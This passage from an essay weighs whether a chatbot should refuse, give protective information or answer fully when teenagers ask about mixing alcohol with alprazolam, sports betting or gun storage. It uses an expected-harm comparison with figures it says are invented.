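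Opponents of age gates have their strongest case against services that shut out everyone who won't prove their age. Their case is weaker against ChatGPT's current system, which still answers unverified adults but may apply teen rules to them. They also have to explain what a chatbot should do when a 13-year-old asks where to buy vodka. It could refuse anyone who mentions being underage, but a child who learned this would stop mentioning it.

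### Three ways to answer a 15-year-old

A chatbot can refuse a question, answer with protective information, or answer in full.

| Question | Refuse | Protective information | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can I drink tonight after taking alprazolam at noon? | No warning | Don't drink tonight, the signs of an emergency, when to call an ambulance | The same, plus an estimate of when he could drink |
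| What does "−6.5" mean, and how can I bet on it? | No explanation | The point spread, the break-even rate and the bookmaker's margin | The same, plus how to open an account |
| How should my father store his gun? | No advice | Unloaded and locked, ammunition separate, keys and codes kept from children | The same, plus how someone might open the lock |

Whether an answer is safer than a refusal depends on how many teenagers go ahead and how dangerous it is for those who do. Let d be the share who go ahead and h the chance of serious harm for each of them. Answering is safer than refusing when

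d(answer) × h(answer) < d(refuse) × h(refuse)

Suppose 1,000 teenagers ask the question about alprazolam. The figures below are invented.

| Response | Teenagers who drink | Chance of serious harm for each | Expected number harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 300 | 2% | 6 |
| Protective information | 240 | 1.5% | 3.6 |
| Full answer | 320 | 1.5% | 4.8 |

In this example, the warning persuades 60 teenagers not to drink, and knowing when to call an ambulance makes drinking less dangerous for the rest. The full answer does better than refusing, but worse than protective information because some teenagers treat the estimate as permission.

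Refusing would be safer than giving protective information only if more than 400 of the 1,000 drank after receiving it, since 400 × 1.5% is also 6. That would be over a third more drinkers than after a refusal. The school trials showed no sign of such an increase, though they tested courses rather than chatbots.

For an adult, the number of people harmed isn't the only consideration. A full answer might do slightly more harm than protective information alone, but an adult has a stronger claim than a minor to see the estimate and decide what to do with it.

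The same comparison favours refusing to help a boy open a betting account in his brother's name. If that help raised the number of boys who bet from 400 to 500 in every 1,000, and 5% of bettors came to harm either way, five more boys in every 1,000 would be harmed. The chatbot can still explain the odds to him. Refusing to give advice on locking up the gun has no such benefit, because the advice gives nobody a new way to get to it.
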